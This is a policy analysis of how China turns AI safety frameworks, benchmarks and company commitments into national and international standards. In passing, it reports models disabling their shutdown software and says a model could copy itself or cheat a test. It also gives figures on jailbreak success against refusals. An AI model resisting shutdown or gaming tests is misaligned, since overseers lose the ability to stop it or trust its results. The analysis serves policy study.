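The Framework's new reference to catastrophic risk is similarly cautious. In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls for active research into consensus rules for catastrophic AI risks, in a sentence that also describes innovation as the first priority. A call for research falls far short of adopting rules, but a Chinese official who wants to propose thresholds for catastrophic risk can now cite the Framework in support.

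Version 3.0 also makes the principle on loss of control more practical. The principle now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and it calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping had used almost the same words about human control in Shanghai in July. The problem is most visible in agents, and companies can do something about them now. The risk is that regulators will treat loss of control as a product fault, such as an office assistant deleting the wrong files, and give less thought to what a more capable model might do before anyone turns it into a product.

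### Two appendices, on grading and on agents

In the Chinese text, Version 3.0 has a three-page appendix on grading risks and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

TC260 introduced the grading system in version 2.0. It sorts AI risks by how intelligent the AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the grading to their field, so that a health ministry, for example, could demand more of a diagnostic tool than of an appointment assistant.

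This approach works well for ordinary applications but less well for frontier risk. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if only one person uses it that way, and even if the developer sold it as a homework helper. Of the three factors, only the level of intelligence would identify such a model as high-risk, and measuring general intelligence is a poor substitute for testing the specific ability. The Shanghai framework, by contrast, starts with dangerous capabilities and then covers who might exploit them and where.

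### A guide that regulators can use as a yardstick

Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that version 3.0 of the Framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the Chinese text of the interview, carried in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company.

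The interviewer also pointed out that version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models, whereas the Shanghai framework's red lines concern whether a developer should release a model. A ban on misuse gives the authorities grounds to punish a user in China, but it does little about users in other countries and does not restrict the developer's decision to publish.

### From the Framework to a list of standards

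In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 published a draft called the AI Safety Standards System V1.0. It maps the existing and planned standards needed to put the Framework into practice. The standards it lists for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster.

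In spring 2026, however, Concordia AI found that TC260 had not yet updated the map to reflect version 2.0 of the Framework. The official plan for standards was therefore still based on a text that treated loss of control as a remote scenario.

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group on AI safety whose tasks include a revision. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it. Previously, a group on emerging technologies handled AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

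Zhou's appointment is the best sign that frontier risk could enter the standards. Zhou's laboratory wrote the Shanghai framework with Concordia AI, which has also joined WG9. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and raised the possibility of countries recognising each other's test results.

The four vice-chairs represent other priorities. One comes from CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, and the other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. These institutions know far more about hackers, fraud and illegal content than about pathogens or deceptive models.

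WG9 had 89 member organisations when it first met, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The members discussed eight proposals for new standards, five standards already under way and the translation of two standards into foreign languages.

### What WG9 is working on

On 4 April, TC260 published six priorities for 2026. Most of them have little to do with frontier risk.

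| Priority for 2026 | Does it touch frontier risk? |
|---|---|
| Classification and grading of AI applications | Possibly, through the "level of intelligence" factor |
| Maturity of AI security capabilities | At most indirectly |
| Anthropomorphic services, such as AI companions | No; content, data, dependence on AI and child protection |
| Agent safety | Partly; it covers control over individual agents |
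| Safety guardrails | Depends on what the guardrails must block |
| Data security and personal information | No |

None of the six mentions biological or chemical misuse, although the Framework has covered both. Grading moved fastest from the Framework to a standard. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

Two of WG9's projects are mandatory standards. The one on anthropomorphic services shows how closely a standard can follow the CAC's wishes. It will supply the technical detail for aims set by the CAC's rules on AI companions. TC260 planned the standard alongside the draft rules, which the CAC published in December 2025. When the final rules came out in April 2026, the drafters had to revise the standard to match. SESEC reports that WG9's leaders expect its approval in April 2027.

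The CAC proposed the other mandatory standard, on agent applications, and China Mobile leads the drafting. It covers an agent's identity, the permissions and tools it may use, the data it collects, human intervention in risky operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The market regulator still went ahead with a mandatory standard in its notice of June 2026.

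The shutdown requirement comes closer than anything else in these projects to addressing loss of control. How much it achieves will depend on the test. Checking that a cooperative agent stops when an inspector presses a button would show only that the button works. Since DeepSeek's V4 Pro and other models have been able to disable their shutdown software, a useful test would give the agent a reason to keep going and the means to interfere with the button.

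TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first is a general security framework for agents, and the others would cover areas such as testing, connections between agents and groups of agents working together. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but the report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

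Another working group, WG8, has proposed two standards on AI and data. One would require checks when an agent retrieves data, calls tools or stores memories. It would also require a second human check, where necessary, in settings such as critical infrastructure. The other covers personal information and would let users opt out of training on their data in four clicks or fewer. Both address real problems, but neither would require developers to assess whether their models are dangerous.

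### GB/T 45654, a finished standard

GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It grew out of a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 (translated by CSET). That document sorts 31 risks into five groups. Eight risks concern content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial wrongs such as intellectual property breaches, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

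A provider has to build three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them. The 2024 document set these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| What the questions test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable, across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
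| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test limits how often a model can refuse harmless questions, because a company could otherwise pass the second test by making its model refuse anything remotely sensitive. The harmless questions have to cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, among other subjects. A model would therefore fail if it declined to discuss Chinese politics instead of giving acceptable answers.

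The requirements are precise enough for an official to check because they set the number of questions a company must ask and the score it needs. Neither the AIIA commitments nor most Western scaling policies do this.

GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, but providers of public chatbots have to meet it to pass the security assessment that precedes registration with the CAC. Under the 2024 document, providers were to assess their compliance with every requirement before applying, either themselves or through an outside assessor, and submit the results with supporting evidence. If the CAC is not satisfied, it can withhold registration, and the company cannot lawfully launch the service.

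The 2024 document covered frontier risk in one paragraph. It advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, like the previous year's drafts, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

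### What a frontier-risk standard would need

TC260 could write a frontier-risk standard the same way, with a list of risks, tests and a pass mark, and a regulator would refuse permission to any model that failed.

| Part | Generative AI services | A frontier-risk counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 31, mostly about harmful or illegal content | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | Very little |
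| Tests | Banks of questions | Difficult tasks, with the model's safeguards on and off | Agreed tasks that a model does not recognise as a test |
| Pass mark | Share of acceptable answers and refusals | A level of capability or risk that is too high | Agreement on the level |
| Timing | Before a public service opens | Before weights are published, and for some risks during training | A legal duty at those points |
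| Failure | No registration | No release, or a restricted one | Authority to stop an open release |

The 95% pass mark cannot carry over unchanged to frontier risks. A model tested on 300 questions can pass while answering 15 that it should have refused. That may be tolerable for rude jokes, but not for instructions on culturing a dangerous virus. If a model refuses such a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The risk is worse once someone finds a phrasing that works, because real attempts are not independent and the same phrasing will probably work again.

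Refusal rates are also a poor measure of risk for open-weight models, because further training can undo the refusals. A frontier standard would have to measure the most a model can do, for example by testing whether it can find a flaw in real software or correct a novice's mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Such tests are expensive, and publishing them would show attackers what to learn. Some of the groundwork has been done, since the Shanghai laboratory has run tests of this kind and CAICT added frontier risks to its own benchmark in February 2026.

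Regulators could address misuse through the existing content rules, for example by adding weapon recipes to the list of harmful outputs that a chatbot must refuse to produce. TC260 has already done something similar in its September 2025 guide to AI emergencies, which counts an AI sharing hacking techniques as an example of a content security incident, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Content rules are not suited to loss of control, because a model could copy itself or cheat in a test without producing any forbidden text.

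The largest gap is legal. Registration applies when a company opens a service to the public, but a developer that publishes weights can let others run the service. The drafters of two proposals for a Chinese AI law, writing in *Science* with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models, and they recommended more caution with frontier models. Until that exemption changes, even an excellent frontier standard enforced through registration would not cover the publication of weights, which is the release that matters most for many Chinese models.

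A new law could close the gap. In spring 2026, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed requiring developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. It is uncertain whether the state will adopt anything like this. Two articles in state media that April argued against a comprehensive AI law, saying it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

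### Are the Frameworks a preview of standards?

Analysts disagree about how much the Frameworks reveal about later standards and regulations. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 could preview coming technical standards and perhaps regulations. Their best evidence is that TC260 released it to a domestic audience at a cybersecurity event, although China could have presented it at the UN General Assembly the following week. Version 1.0 had also already led to domestic standards. When version 1.0 came out, SESEC similarly expected new Chinese standards to follow that version's basic elements.

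TC260's record on frontier risk since then is disappointing. Its 2025 national standards left the subject out, but they were drafted before version 1.0, so they are a weak test of its influence. The emergency guide is a fairer test because TC260 issued it about a week after version 2.0. The guide sets four levels of severity and explains how companies should prepare for incidents, contain them and report them to regulators. But it does not mention loss of control, and the only dangerous misuse it mentions is cyberattacks. Concordia AI points out that the procedures might still be useful in a worse emergency.

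The sceptical reading has support from people close to Chinese policy. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the Chinese industry were still mainly concerned with American chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance, AI companions and copyright. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over AI in late 2025, but ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

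That ranking looks dated after the break-ins of summer 2026, and the CAC's position seems to have changed. In May it jointly issued guidelines on agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. A Concordia AI brief on 10 September reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Three days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

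The two readings are compatible if each risk is considered separately. For agents, the Framework has been a good guide to the standards, because companies are already selling agents, several agencies have issued warnings about them and the CAC wants binding rules. Standards on cyberattacks may follow, since the security agencies have an obvious interest in the subject. For biological misuse and dangerous models not yet in a product, the Framework has so far led to no known project in TC260's 2026 programme. A revised Standards System from WG9 would be the best evidence of a change, particularly if it included a standard for testing dangerous capabilities before release.

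### Political content inside safety standards

Sheehan and Singer take the Frameworks seriously, but they write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so. The 2024 document on generative AI supports this view. Its first group of risks is mostly political and other illegal content, and the refusal test must include separate questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The emergency guide lists content security first among the types of incident, and it gives AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level.

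Version 3.0 still shows traces of the same priority. TC260 warns that attackers can use malicious prompts to get past a model's safeguards and make it output illegal information. A Western developer would probably think first of help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Under Chinese law, illegal information can include such help, but it also includes political speech that other countries protect. Another passage lists foreign export controls among the security risks to AI because they threaten the supply of chips and software. Few governments outside China would list export controls as an AI risk, least of all those that restrict chip exports themselves.

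These requirements limit what another country could adopt. It could keep the method, including the question banks, random samples and pass marks, but drop the list and replace questions about the Chinese political system with its own. Many regulators might welcome that, because writing a testing procedure from scratch is hard. The Framework would need less editing than the generative AI standard. SESEC described version 1.0 as neutral, adaptable and well suited to international adoption. TC260 has published English texts of all three versions.

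Test results are less useful abroad than test methods. A 90% pass rate in the main test covers all 31 risks, so a foreign buyer who sees only the total cannot separate the model's performance on privacy or terrorism from its handling of criticism of the Chinese government. A model could lose marks in China for an answer that a foreign buyer would consider honest. Reporting a separate score for each risk would solve much of this. A frontier-risk standard would gain acceptance abroad more easily, because hardly any government wants a chatbot to help with nerve gas, but TC260 would have to keep the frontier-risk tests separate from the political ones.

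## The industry ministry's route from commitments to tests and standards

The AIIA commitments came from the industry ministry's side of the government, although binding rules on frontier risk would probably come from TC260. The ministry's side has its own way of turning commitments into standards. The ministry's institute, CAICT, gathers commitments from companies, tests their models and drafts standards with them. This produces tests and voluntary standards quickly, but neither this process nor the AIIA commitments have yet produced a rule on what a company must do when its model does badly in a test.

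### From a promise to a standard

A text can start in the AIIA as a commitment or a guide to good practice. CAICT can build a test around it, and the AIIA can publish the requirements as a group standard. The ministry can issue an industry standard to cover its whole sector, and the national standards authority can later approve a national one. No law requires this order, and a text can stop at any step.

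CAICT intends the commitments to lead at least to testing. In the announcement accompanying CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), it promised to work with the signatories to put the text into practice through disclosure and "test verification".

SESEC reports that the AIIA had 1,439 member organisations by February 2026 and published 58 technical specifications in 2025. Few of these specifications are likely to concern frontier risk, since the working groups the alliance set up that year cover agriculture, ports and AI service providers.

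The ministry's committee for industry standards is MIIT/TC1. According to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*, it was the ministry's first standardisation committee and held its inaugural meeting on 27 December 2024, three days after the 17 companies signed the AIIA commitments. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) lists AI risk management in its remit. Its 41 members include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which had all signed the commitments. A year later, more than 800 organisations had joined and 88 standards had passed review in the working groups, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

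Severe risks do not seem to have been a priority for the ministry. Its draft plan, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (工业和信息化部, 2025), lists 46 AI standards, all recommended. Ten are for the steel industry. MIIT/TC1 was responsible for 27, and CAICT was to help draft all 27. Five of these concern agents, and DeepSeek is among the drafters of another, on the maturity of open-source models. None of the 46 titles contains the word *anquan*. This was only one batch, but it gives an idea of what the ministry usually standardises.

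The rules on industry standards would also limit what the ministry could write about frontier risk. Once TC260 had issued a recommended national standard (GB/T) on the subject, the ministry could not issue an industry standard on it, because the national standard takes precedence. According to the communications industry's standards association (CCSA, 2024), industry standards also may not set technical requirements that cut across ministries and industries, or contain rules on licensing, certification or approval. The ministry therefore couldn't use one to make a model's release depend on official permission.

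### How far agent safety has got

Agent safety has come closest to passing through all the steps, although several separate documents have carried it.

| Step | What has happened in agent safety |
|---|---|
| Commitment | 13 companies signed in February 2026 |
| Best-practice guide | The AIIA published one in April 2026 |
| CAICT test | Agents on phones and other devices, first quarter of 2026 |
| Industry standard | One in drafting on the security of the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data |
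| National standard | A security framework in drafting; a mandatory standard planned in June 2026 |

The guide covers agents like OpenClaw, which can run commands, read files and control a browser on the user's machine. AIIA (2026) lists CAICT and seven companies as its main drafters: Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. All the companies except StepFun had signed the AIIA commitments.

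The guide ends with a checklist of 52 items, 22 for organisations and individuals that use agents and 30 for companies that supply them. An auditor could check most of the following measures from the checklist. Suppliers should switch off high-risk tools by default and require a person to confirm actions such as running scripts. Users should define what triggers an alarm, name the people responsible for each level of alarm and set a time limit for their response. Users should also prepare steps for stopping the agent, cancelling its passwords and keys, and isolating the machines it runs on.

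The guide also warns of "cascading loss of control", in which an attacker hijacks one agent and uses it to reach others. That is an ordinary security problem on a larger scale. The checklist would help against a model that resists correction, but the drafters did not have such a model in mind.

On 1 July, TC260 released its own guideline on assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. In its June notice, the Standardization Administration of China named three drafters for the mandatory standard on agents, and CAICT was not among them. The three are China Mobile, the national cybersecurity emergency response team and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which also belongs to the industry ministry.

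Standards for technical performance have advanced further along the ministry's route than any text on frontier risk. By the end of 2025, MIIT/TC1 had finalised an industry standard for testing embodied AI, and CAICT had used it in a first round of tests with six companies, covering nine real-world scenarios. SESEC reports that the ITU had accepted it as the basis for an international standard.

### What CAICT's benchmark has tested

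CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models, in April 2024 and recruits participants with the AIIA's help. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. Some of its topics, such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", were close to loss of control, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The published results then narrowed, and the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. In results that CAICT included in a later report, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%.

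CAICT's most useful published results for frontier risk came from a test in July 2025 of 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Concordia AI gives the main findings:

- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
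- Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- When the task was to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

These failure rates are high, but a model that did badly in CAICT's test could still pass the CAC's security assessment. The assessment requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, using a bank of direct questions, whereas CAICT's testers were trying to get around the refusals.

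Version 2.0, which the AIIA presented on 3 February 2026 and CAICT released a week later, covers severe risks again. It added tests for sectors such as energy and finance, tests for agents, and a frontier dimension covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. A Western evaluator would find the frontier topics familiar, apart from self-awareness.

CAICT has been slower to run the new tests than to announce them. Its first results for 2026 covered on-device agents, which seldom produced harmful content, though many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The next round, planned for June and July, included coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and automated tests of agents. Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0. It also found no clear date by which CAICT would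 test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

ChinAI reports that Chinese companies can register their models for the 2026 round, after which CAICT issues certificates and publishes results. CAICT has so far kept most results anonymous, which probably makes companies more willing to take part, since they can seek a certificate with less risk of being named if they do badly. But anonymity also makes the results less useful to everyone else. A bank choosing a coding model learns that two of 15 were high-risk, but not which two to avoid. Registration is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

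### Why loss of control ranks low

CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025. Its report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Risks that are severe, likely and already present in current systems rank high. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries rank in the middle because they are likely but less severe. CAICT considered loss of control extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

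Ranking risks this way is common and sensible for allocating a small budget, but it works poorly for a danger that can grow quickly. If regulators wait until loss of control is likely, they may have little time to write and test a standard.

Version 2.0 came out less than three months after the report. The two are consistent if CAICT added the frontier dimension as the preparation it had recommended. But the tests it scheduled next match the ranking more closely than they match the new benchmark. Concordia AI points out that the report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks.

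In the same report, CAICT writes that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but foreign ones concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. In a test that shows this Chinese focus, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk.

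### A second benchmark from the same ministry

On 13 July 2026, another of the ministry's institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help it build a separate safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the institute considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standardised testing platform to help industry comply with the rules. CAICT had released version 2.0 of its framework five months earlier.

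The new benchmark will assess generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It has no separate category for frontier risk. "Value alignment" could cover some frontier risks, but in a Chinese compliance test the phrase may equally mean agreement with official values.

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's 2024 document on generative AI also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the institute has probably adopted that list. If so, one of the industry ministry's institutes is building a tool to measure compliance with the CAC's requirements. It would help companies prepare for registration, but it would add nothing on loss of control or biological misuse.

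### Overlap and competition with TC260

The two sides planned some of this overlap. The industry ministry and the CAC were among the bodies that issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which sets out how China should develop AI standards. The ministry is also active in national standards. Its *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (July 2026) explains a series of national standards on how agents connect with one another.

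Another competitor to MIIT/TC1 is SAC/SC42, the national AI standards committee under the market regulator. SAC/SC42 had developed more than 80 standards by mid-2025, and SESEC expects the two may compete to shape Chinese AI standards. They compete mostly over AI in general, while competition over safety is mainly between CAICT and TC260.

Wei Kai of CAICT has a role in most of these bodies, as secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, head of the AIIA's general group and a vice-chair of TC260's WG9. Wei is also listed first among the experts who worked on the OpenClaw guide. Wei can therefore tell TC260's drafters what companies have promised and how their models performed, and can warn the AIIA if a group standard is about to conflict with a national one, which makes two contradictory sets of requirements less likely.

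Wei's position does not give CAICT control over TC260's standards, because Wei is one of four vice-chairs and the CAC guides the committee. CAICT was not a named drafter of the mandatory standard on agents, which went ahead three months after Wei joined WG9's leadership.

The ministry's side is more likely than TC260 to codify the AIIA commitments as they stand. CAICT led the work on the text, the signatories already sit on its committees, and the projects in the March 2025 plan had only 12 months each. A group or industry standard on red-teaming before release, for example, would be close to what the companies have already promised. TC260 is more likely to write any binding requirements, because a national standard can cover all sectors and the CAC can refuse to register a service that does not meet it. If China ever adopts thresholds for frontier models, CAICT may well supply the tests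 while TC260 writes the rule.

### Where the route breaks

Even if CAICT ran every test in version 2.0 and published the results by name, it could check only part of what the companies promised. A benchmark measures a model at a particular moment, while the commitments cover what a company does, including after it sees the result.

| What the companies promised | What a test of the model can show | What else an auditor would need |
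|---|---|---|
| A safety leader and a specialised team | Nothing | Staff records and interviews |
| Red-teaming before release or update | How the model behaves now | Dated records of the company's own tests |
| Protection of training and business data | Whether the model leaks some of it | A security audit |
| Disclosure of the model's limits | Whether the disclosures are accurate | Very little |
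| Guarding against misuse in high-risk scenarios | Whether the model helps with dangerous tasks | Records of what the company did about it |

The last row matters most for frontier risk. If CAICT rates a coding model high-risk, neither the benchmark nor the commitments specify whether the developer should delay its next release, retrain the model, warn its users or do nothing. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches the High threshold.

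Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting to the government, according to ChinAI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a future law to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. The State Council would need a criterion for using that power, and a CAICT test could provide one if officials agreed on what score was too high.

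A standard for companies could close much of the gap without a new law. It would specify the test result at which a developer must act, who in the company decides, how soon, and what record they must keep. The AIIA's guide already has similar instructions for when an office agent starts behaving strangely, including alarm thresholds, named people and time limits. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and MiniMax helped write those instructions for users of agents, and could write similar ones for their own model releases.

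## How a Chinese proposal could become an ITU or ISO/IEC standard

Chinese organisations propose much of the ITU's work on AI security and take part in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. But neither the ITU nor SC 42 appears to have published a standard that sets thresholds for dangerous models, tests for dangerous capabilities or deals with loss of control. The closest work is a handful of recent projects, and the one most like a dangerous-capability test came from the Netherlands.

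### From a contribution to an ITU Recommendation

Suppose CAICT wants to turn the loss-of-control tests in its AI Safety Benchmark into an international standard. At ITU-T, it would first send a written contribution to a study group, one of the committees that do the technical work. Companies and research institutes can join ITU-T alongside states, so CAICT could submit the proposal itself. Study Group 17 (SG17), which handles security, would be the natural choice. Study Group 21 has produced Recommendations on foundation models, and Study Group 13 works on future networks.

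The study group then decides whether to open a work item, which is an entry in its programme with a scope and a target date. Work items are easy to get. At its June 2026 meeting, SG17 opened 71 of the 78 that members had proposed, according to ITU (2026). When a company announces that the ITU has "accepted" its proposal, the announcement often means only that drafting can start.

Once editors have a mature draft, the text goes through one of two approval procedures. The Alternative Approval Process (AAP), set out in Recommendation A.8, is for purely technical texts. The study group "consents" to the draft, and ITU-T opens a four-week last call. If nobody raises a substantive problem, the text becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise, the editors revise it for a further review or take it back to the study group, which can approve it if no more than one member state is opposed.

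Resolution 1 of ITU-T's governing assembly sets out the Traditional Approval Process (TAP) for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The study group "determines" that the draft is ready, and the ITU then consults its member states. At least 70% of those that reply must agree before the study group can consider approving the text. At the meeting, any member state can block the text by opposing it, while companies can argue their case but cannot block it.

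The fast procedure can take less than two months from consent to approval. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), a Recommendation on benchmarks for the kind of models behind today's chatbots, took 51 days. A companion text on general assessment criteria took 58 days later the same year, according to ITU. By contrast, three AI Recommendations approved under TAP in July 2026 had reached determination about nine months earlier, around October 2025, according to a list that ISO (2026) circulated to members. One of them, on robots that inspect transport tunnels, therefore went through a slower and more political review than the Recommendation on foundation models.

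A text on frontier risk would probably have to use the ITU's Traditional Approval Process (TAP), because deciding when a developer must stop is a policy matter. Study Group 17 (SG17) already uses TAP for all 12 Recommendations that its new AI security group began in June. The AI security group's other six new items are technical reports, which SG17 approves by agreement and which set no requirements. Recommendations are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

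Approval is not automatic. In June, SG17 approved ten texts under TAP but did not approve an eleventh, on digital watermarking.

### From a proposal to an ISO/IEC standard

CAICT would have no vote in SC 42, and it would need the Standardization Administration of China to put its proposal forward. The members that matter most are the P-members, national standards bodies that have undertaken to participate and vote. The ISO/IEC Directives set out the usual stages:

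| Stage | What happens | What the text needs |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | Members vote on the subject, scope and plan | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least five of them in a committee of SC 42's size |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Agreement within the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | Consensus; if that is in doubt, two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough |
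| Draft International Standard | All national bodies can vote | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft, if there is one | National bodies vote yes or no | The same two conditions |

The second condition in the later ballots lets a minority block a draft. Suppose CAICT's tests have reached the Draft International Standard stage. Thirty P-members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and six other national bodies vote in favour. The draft meets the first condition because 20 out of 30 is exactly two-thirds. It fails the second, despite 26 votes in favour, because 10 of the 36 votes, or 27.8%, are negative.

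The Directives exclude abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons from the count. If two of the ten opponents had objected to a Chinese text without giving technical reasons, the count would be eight against out of 34, or 23.5%, and the draft would pass. Opponents therefore need technical objections, which would be easy to find because tests for loss of control are immature.

CAICT could also seek a Technical Specification instead of an International Standard. ISO and IEC use Technical Specifications for subjects that are still developing. Only two-thirds of the P-members that vote need to approve one, so the original vote of 20 to 10 would be enough.

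A national body may also ask for a fast track, which sends an existing standard straight to the vote on a Draft International Standard. A finished Chinese GB/T on frontier risk could skip the early drafting this way, but the same blocking minority would apply, and foreign experts would have had little say in the text.

A single country has less power in SC 42 than in the ITU. In October 2024, SC 42 supported a nine-month extension for another project over Britain's objection (ISO/IEC, 2024). Under the ITU's Traditional Approval Process (TAP), one government can stop a finished text. The United States would therefore find it easier to block a Chinese frontier-risk standard in the ITU than in SC 42, provided its delegates attended and objected, and China could do the same to an American text. This runs against the common fear that China could push a frontier-risk standard through the ITU over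 American objections.

### What Chinese organisations have proposed and led

American delegates do not seem to take SG17 very seriously. The ITU counted 221 contributions to the June 2026 meeting, dividing some of them between countries. South Korea accounted for 78.3 and China for 72.6, together more than two-thirds of the total, while Britain had 18.5 and the United States had one. But American industry is represented, since the study group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, works for the American company Broadcom (TelecomTV, *What’s the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*).

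Much of the Chinese work concerns agents. CAICT, China Mobile and Ant Group support ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*, which covers how agents call tools and other agents. CAICT, Ant Group and China Telecom proposed security requirements for groups of agents on users' devices in ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.sr-taimas* (2025). In August 2026, CAICT proposed ways of testing agents that help run telecoms networks in ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.ste-AIA-tn* (2026). The industry ministry supports ITU's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, as do China Mobile, Vivo and ZTE.

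Companies proposed two other projects without CAICT. China Telecom and Vivo proposed methods for evaluating the security of agents in ITU's *Proposal for new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2025). ITU's *Proposal for new work item X.aplm-aia* (2026), from China Unicom, proposes a standard on granting and withdrawing agents' permissions. CAICT and China Mobile are also working on language models themselves, but their project, ITU's *Security control methods for data of large language models*, is about protecting data.

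Most of the companies behind these projects, including Ant Group, China Mobile, Vivo and ZTE, are also AIIA signatories, so they already link the Chinese commitments to international standards. However, their ITU projects cover the security of agents and data, where the AIIA text is most concrete. The projects come from telecoms operators, phone and equipment makers and Ant Group, not from DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax.

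The ITU's finished Recommendations on foundation models are mostly about measuring how well a model works. The table of contents of the March 2025 benchmark Recommendation lists understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, but no heading covers weapons, cyberattacks or attempts to escape control. ITU's entry for the Recommendation names four editors but not their employers, so it does not show whether CAICT or a Chinese company led the work.

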